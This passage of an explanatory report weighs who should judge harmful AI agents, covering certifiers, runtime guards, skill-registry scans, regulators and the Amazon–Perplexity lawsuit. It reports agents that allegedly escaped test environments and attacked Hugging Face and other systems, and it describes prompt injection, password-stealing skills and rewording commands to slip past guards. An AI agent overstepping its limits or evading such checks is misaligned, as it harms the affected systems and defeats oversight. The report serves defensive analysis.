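| | Installing software that borrows the user's connection or other resources |

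AppEsteem also tightened its rules on installers, which must now tell users that they are installing something, let them cancel, and stay open at the end until the user closes them.

These limits still require explicit consent for the most dangerous changes. A local agent that records the screen would probably need it, because AppEsteem treats screen monitoring as a reduction in security. But an agent's maker could now treat a line on a web page as consent to collect usage data, and the experiments by Good and colleagues suggest that many people would not take in what that line says.

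Google and Microsoft set consent rules for other companies too. Google's *FAQ* (2021) calls for clear disclosure and meaningful choice in apps that come bundled with its products. Microsoft Advertising's *Software and downloads policies* require advertised software to give clear, unequivocal notice, and bar advertisers from putting important terms only in the licence. It is debatable whether the line on the browsers' download pages would meet these rules, but no outside body with power over Google or Microsoft applies the rules to them.

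A dominant company can also raise standards. After Microsoft announced stricter rules on alarming "free scans" in 2018, AppEsteem wrote a matching requirement and began enforcing it that December. AppEsteem said the discussions were difficult partly because the rule affected some antivirus companies.

### AppEsteem and the Clean Software Alliance

An independent body avoids the conflict of interest in judging its own agent, but it still needs an income. AppEsteem, for example, gets its income from the software makers it certifies. It charges antivirus companies nothing, even when it helps them with complaints from those makers. In October 2018 it replaced a free certification programme with paid reviews, according to AppEsteem's *Our new pay-as-you-go pricing option* (2018). Premium subscribers also get membership of CleanApps.org, a trade group, and unlimited advice on compliance.

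AppEsteem's founder, Dennis Batchelder, had earlier helped start the Clean Software Alliance while he worked at Microsoft. According to SecurityWeek's *Behind the Scenes in the Deceptive App Wars*, he hoped the alliance would advise on criteria and AppEsteem would enforce them. He resigned from the alliance's advisory board after it began a confidential investigation of AppEsteem. He then set up CleanApps.org and recruited its first board from AppEsteem's customers before handing the organization over.

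The alliance published a report criticizing AppEsteem in May 2018. SecurityWeek agreed that AppEsteem seemed reluctant to call out antivirus products, even though McAfee's often arrived with other downloads, and that an app could turn deceptive the day after receiving its annual certificate. But SecurityWeek also thought that the alliance's proposals would have taken away AppEsteem's power to enforce its rules, and that the alliance had achieved little itself. AppEsteem's *Deceptors wish we’d stop calling them out* (2018) took the report as a sign that the list was working. It pointed out that makers could get free help leaving the list, and up to 30 days' warning if they registered.

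In July 2024 the alliance attacked again, after what it called an 18-month investigation. The Clean Software Alliance (2024) made four main complaints:

- Batchelder's dual role at AppEsteem and AMTSO could put pressure on antivirus companies to follow AppEsteem's lists.
- AppEsteem imposed requirements that many antivirus companies did not support.
- Some certified apps broke AppEsteem's own rules, and some makers reported higher fees for recertification after AppEsteem had delisted them.
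- Fees paid to AppEsteem funded CleanApps.org, which was supposed to represent software makers independently.

AppEsteem replied that the attack was retaliation by Rise, the bundling company whose chief legal officer ran the alliance. Rise was spun off from IronSource, whose former chief technology officer was one of the alliance members quoted in the press release. AppEsteem said that most of the alliance's examples were based on misreadings of its rules. AppEsteem admitted and apologised for one mistake, a certified app that did not tell users they could not cancel its installation.

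The alliance's ties to Rise are a good reason to doubt its motives, but they do not refute its complaint about how AppEsteem is organised. AppEsteem is the "sole decider" of disputes over the samples in its test of antivirus products. AMTSO (2024) reviewed the test that June and recorded no objections from the four antivirus companies that commented in the first round. That is limited reassurance, since Batchelder ran AMTSO at the time. The alliance's demand for outside oversight was therefore reasonable, although a trade group led by an executive of a company under scrutiny would be a poor choice to provide it.

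Paid certification would be riskier for agents than for ordinary apps. AppEsteem can afford to lose the fees from one maker of a PDF converter. But only a few companies make the most popular agents, and a certifier that depended on their fees might find it much harder to fail one of their products.

### Comparing the possible judges

| Judge | Independence | Speed | Access to evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
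| Platform owner, such as Microsoft | Poor if it sells an agent | Can block a file within seconds | Data from a great many computers, but not from a rival's servers | To the company itself, then sometimes to a court |
| Antivirus company | Better if it sells no agent, but it may fear annoying customers | Hours or days once it decides to act | Its customers' computers | To each company separately, which can take months |
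| Shared standards body | Depends on who pays for it and who runs it | Months to agree a new rule | Its own tests and whatever makers disclose | Usually to the body itself |
| Regulator, such as the FTC | Sells no competing product, but political priorities can affect it | Often years | Can demand contracts and internal records | To the courts |

Who should decide depends on the kind of harm. If a skill steals passwords, blocking it quickly matters most. Any competent analyst can check the evidence, so it matters little whether the company that blocks the skill also sells an agent.

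The sponsored shopping agent should have a slower and more independent judge. A standards body could pay for the thousand or more test purchases needed to detect a small bias, and run the same tests on Microsoft's and Google's agents as on everyone else's. Antivirus companies could fund the body jointly, or every agent maker could pay it a fee that did not depend on the result. If the tests showed a bias, a regulator could obtain the contracts that show which shops had paid.

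Even an independent body's verdict would not end every disagreement. EnigmaSoft's *SpyHunter Certified by AppEsteem Compliant with App Certification Requirements ACR-004* announced that AppEsteem had approved the program that Malwarebytes had quarantined as potentially unwanted. The program may have changed since the quarantine, or AppEsteem and Malwarebytes may have applied different criteria, but a user cannot tell which without published reasons.

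Most appeals processes serve software makers who want a label removed. In 2005, Claria could ask Microsoft to review its rating, but the people with Claria's software on their computers did not know about the review. Users also need a way to challenge a decision to clear an agent, especially when the company that cleared it also sells it. Microsoft could publish how its own agents perform against Defender's criteria and let an outside body hear objections.

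## What can be done about a harmful agent short of calling it malware?

Someone who relies on an agent may want security software to stop it from reading saved passwords, or to remove one bad skill, without removing the whole agent. Some newer tools work this selectively. Regulators can also make a company change its practices, and website operators can refuse its agent access.

### Guards that check one action at a time

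A runtime guard checks an agent's actions before they run. One example is HOL Guard, a free, open-source tool that works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, OpenClaw and several other agents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *HOL Guard* that the tool runs on the user's machine, uploads no files and usually takes less than 50 milliseconds to check an action.

Suppose the hijacked shopping agent tries to run a command that reads the browser's saved passwords and sends them to a stranger. HOL Guard breaks the command into its parts, including any command embedded in it. It checks which program would run, which sensitive files it would open, which network address it would contact, and any changes to the files involved. It can then let the command run, warn the user, ask for approval or block it.

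The guard's default setting, "Balanced", asks the user about access to secrets, destructive commands, suspected prompt injection, malicious skills and attempts to gain a lasting foothold on the computer. It only warns about network connections, and it blocks attempts to bypass the guard. "Strict" also acts on weaker evidence, and "Paranoid" interrupts whenever an outside tool server attempts an unfamiliar action.

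Bitdefender, an antivirus company, offers a similar free tool for Macs called AI Guardian. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *'The agent itself has become its own entity to secure'* that the tool gives a verdict on an agent's action before the agent carries it out. It is meant to stop prompt injection, tampering with an agent's tools and unauthorised access to credentials.

A guard that asks the user to approve commands can handle cases like the coding add-on that Sophos blocked for decrypting browser passwords, because a user who wants the add-on to do this can allow it. But the user may not understand the command. Users may also click past a guard that interrupts constantly, as many people did with the software notices that Good and colleagues tested.

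HOL's president, Michael Kantor, told Pogorelec that HOL had no reliable figures on how many users loosen the settings or give up, because the tool does not report usage by default. The package has passed 552,000 downloads, but downloads don't measure how many people have kept the guard switched on.

Attackers can read HOL Guard's published code to learn what triggers it. Kantor argues that keeping detection rules secret adds little security, and that the tool also examines what a command would do. Pogorelec thinks an attacker could probably reword a command to pass the simpler checks, but would find it harder to fool the other checks.

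Pogorelec's article includes no independent measurement of how many harmful actions HOL Guard stops or how many harmless ones it interrupts. HOL calls the product "not a complete prompt-injection preventer". AMTSO's guidelines on agentic security products give testers a common method, but they are not evidence that any particular guard works.

### Lists of agents and checks on skills

An inventory tool finds the agents on a computer without assessing each action they take. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026) describes one that Bitdefender sells to businesses. It scans each Windows computer and lists the AI software there, including assistants inside code editors and servers that connect a model to other tools. Installing such a server often means adding an entry to a settings file, so the server does not appear in the ordinary list of installed programs.

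Bitdefender's tool recognises more than 50 agents and 70,000 skills. It records how each is set up and what it can connect to, but does not inspect prompts, chat histories, credentials or the full contents of files. This limits the intrusion on employees, but also means the tool cannot show what an agent did with its access. The article describing the tool reads like promotional material and has no test results. A similar list could still help a home user whose agent had added a skill by itself.

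Registries can check skills before anyone installs them. In February 2026, after the ClawHavoc campaign had put many malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published there. ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the scan finds it harmless, adds a warning if it looks suspicious and blocks downloads if it appears malicious. An AI model analyzes the skill's instructions as well as its code, since either can be harmful. OpenClaw also said it would rescan published skills daily, and acknowledged that carefully hidden prompt injections could still get through.

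A clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe, because scanners often disagree about skills. Scanning also cannot show what a skill such as Money-radar will fetch later.

### What guards, inventories and scans miss

These tools work best against attackers, but even then an injected instruction can trigger an action that the user normally permits, such as sending an email.

Faults in the model are harder to catch. When a user asks the shopping agent to clear out old receipts, a guard may pause the version that deletes files before it erases a folder, but the user may approve the deletion without noticing a family photograph on the list. An inventory would show only that the agent had access to the folder.

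None of the tools would expose the sponsored version's hidden commission, and a guard on a laptop cannot monitor what Muse or a dot does in the cloud.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits over AI agents

Regulators can obtain a company's internal records, which could expose a hidden commission. But in late 2026, their main actions over AI agents concerned other problems.

CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC was looking into possible breaches of consumer protection law. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the FTC has found a violation. The inquiry could still affect home users if it shows that a company made misleading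 statements to them about an agent's safeguards or its use of their data, since the FTC can treat such statements as deceptive.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*). About 700 agents allegedly took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose security team then spent two weeks on repairs. California claims OpenAI ignored warning signs and continued testing.

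The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which here means interfering with a community's safe use of its property, including its computers. California wants financial penalties and an order requiring safer testing. Such an order would not directly change an agent that someone had already installed at home. The alleged attacks are also weak evidence of how that agent will behave, because California itself says the experimental models lacked protections that released versions normally have.

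One of California's allegations is that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not monitor its models' reasoning live in the relevant tests. The maker of a consumer agent could make a similar false promise about checks on purchases or deletions, and a customer would not need to show that the agent had escaped.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was also preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which could start that month. These too followed incidents in which agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. The EU's AI Act now lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model or restrict the model's access to the market. A restriction could reach agents in people's homes, but it would affect everyone who used the model, including those whose agents had caused no harm.

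### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some disputes concern an agent whose user is happy with it. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon wanted to keep the Assistant off its site, even though customers wanted to use it there.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not operate in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it.

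In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) argued that this evasion interfered with how it manages security risks. It said Perplexity's terms allowed broad collection of customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for security. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add a product to an existing delivery. In a public statement, Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

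Perplexity replied that Comet stored login details only on the user's device. It also accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). In court, Perplexity argued that its users were the ones accessing Amazon's servers. It compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court treated Amazon's refusal as decisive even though the customers had given permission. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold during Perplexity's appeal, then overturned it on 4 August.

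The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return. The user's browser exchanges pages and requests with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users of such agents criminals.

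In a narrow ruling, the Ninth Circuit said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and a footnote preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray note that a website might still sue for breach of contract, trespass or unfair competition.

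Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but it refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then returned to the district court with an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something that its own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on how Perplexity's system worked. No court has finally decided whether Comet may shop on Amazon.

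### The blocks on Muse and ByteDance's phone agent

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that Amazon said Muse failed to identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse could use stored passwords without seeing them.

The Perplexity ruling may not help Meta much. Comet runs on the user's computer, whereas Muse runs inside Meta's systems, so a court could more easily find that Meta itself was accessing Amazon.

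In December 2025 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant could read the screen and operate other apps by simulating taps. Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out, and other Chinese apps, including Alibaba's, restricted the assistant too. Tencent, which owns WeChat, suggested that its existing security checks had caused the problem. ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and limited its use in financial apps and some games. Users lost these functions even though no court or security company had found that the agent harmed them.

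### Why a website's objection is a separate matter

Some of Amazon's complaints, if true, describe harm to users. An agent that stores passwords carelessly puts its user at risk whether or not Amazon objects, and an analyst can judge it by the existing criteria for unwanted software. Amazon's complaint that it never agreed to the agent's visits is about Amazon's own rights.

If security companies labeled an agent unwanted or malicious because a website had refused it, a shop could have a shopping agent removed from its customers' computers without showing that any customer had lost anything. Amazon sells sponsored placements in its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial reason to keep other agents out. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the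 customer.

Concealing an agent from a shop also differs from concealing it from the user. The person who told Comet to buy something knew they were using an agent. AppEsteem has some rules that protect other businesses, such as its ban on taking their commissions, but those rules prohibit specific conduct and do not give every website a veto.

A website's objection can still put the user at risk. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman notes that if the user is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon may be able to act against the user for breaking its terms. A maker that knows a major shop forbids its agent should therefore warn its users. If it hides the ban and users lose their accounts, they have their own complaint against the maker for not warning them.

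### How these measures compare with a malware label

| Measure | Speed | Reversibility | Cost when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime guard pauses an action | A fraction of a second | User approves the action | A short delay or an unfinished task |
| Registry blocks a skill | At upload, or after someone reports it | Registry restores the skill | Users lose one add-on |
| Website blocks an agent | Can start within hours, but the maker may evade it | Website lifts the block | Users lose the agent on that site |
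| Regulator or court restricts a company | Months or years | Appeal or a later order | Can affect every user of a product |
| Security company calls an agent malware | Seconds once it has a detection | User restores the agent, but the maker may need months to clear its name | Users lose the whole agent, and its maker loses customers |

Amazon waited about four months for its injunction and lost it less than five months later. Its technical barrier was much quicker to set up but, by Amazon's account, lasted less than a day. Neither would help much against a skill that can copy every saved password in seconds.

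A guard can act on weaker evidence than a malware label requires, because wrongly pausing a purchase does little damage. Letting a harmful action through can do much more, since changing a setting afterwards cannot undo a transfer of passwords. But a guard protects only the people who install it. If one user's guard catches a password-stealing skill, other users still need the registry to remove the skill and their antivirus products to detect it.
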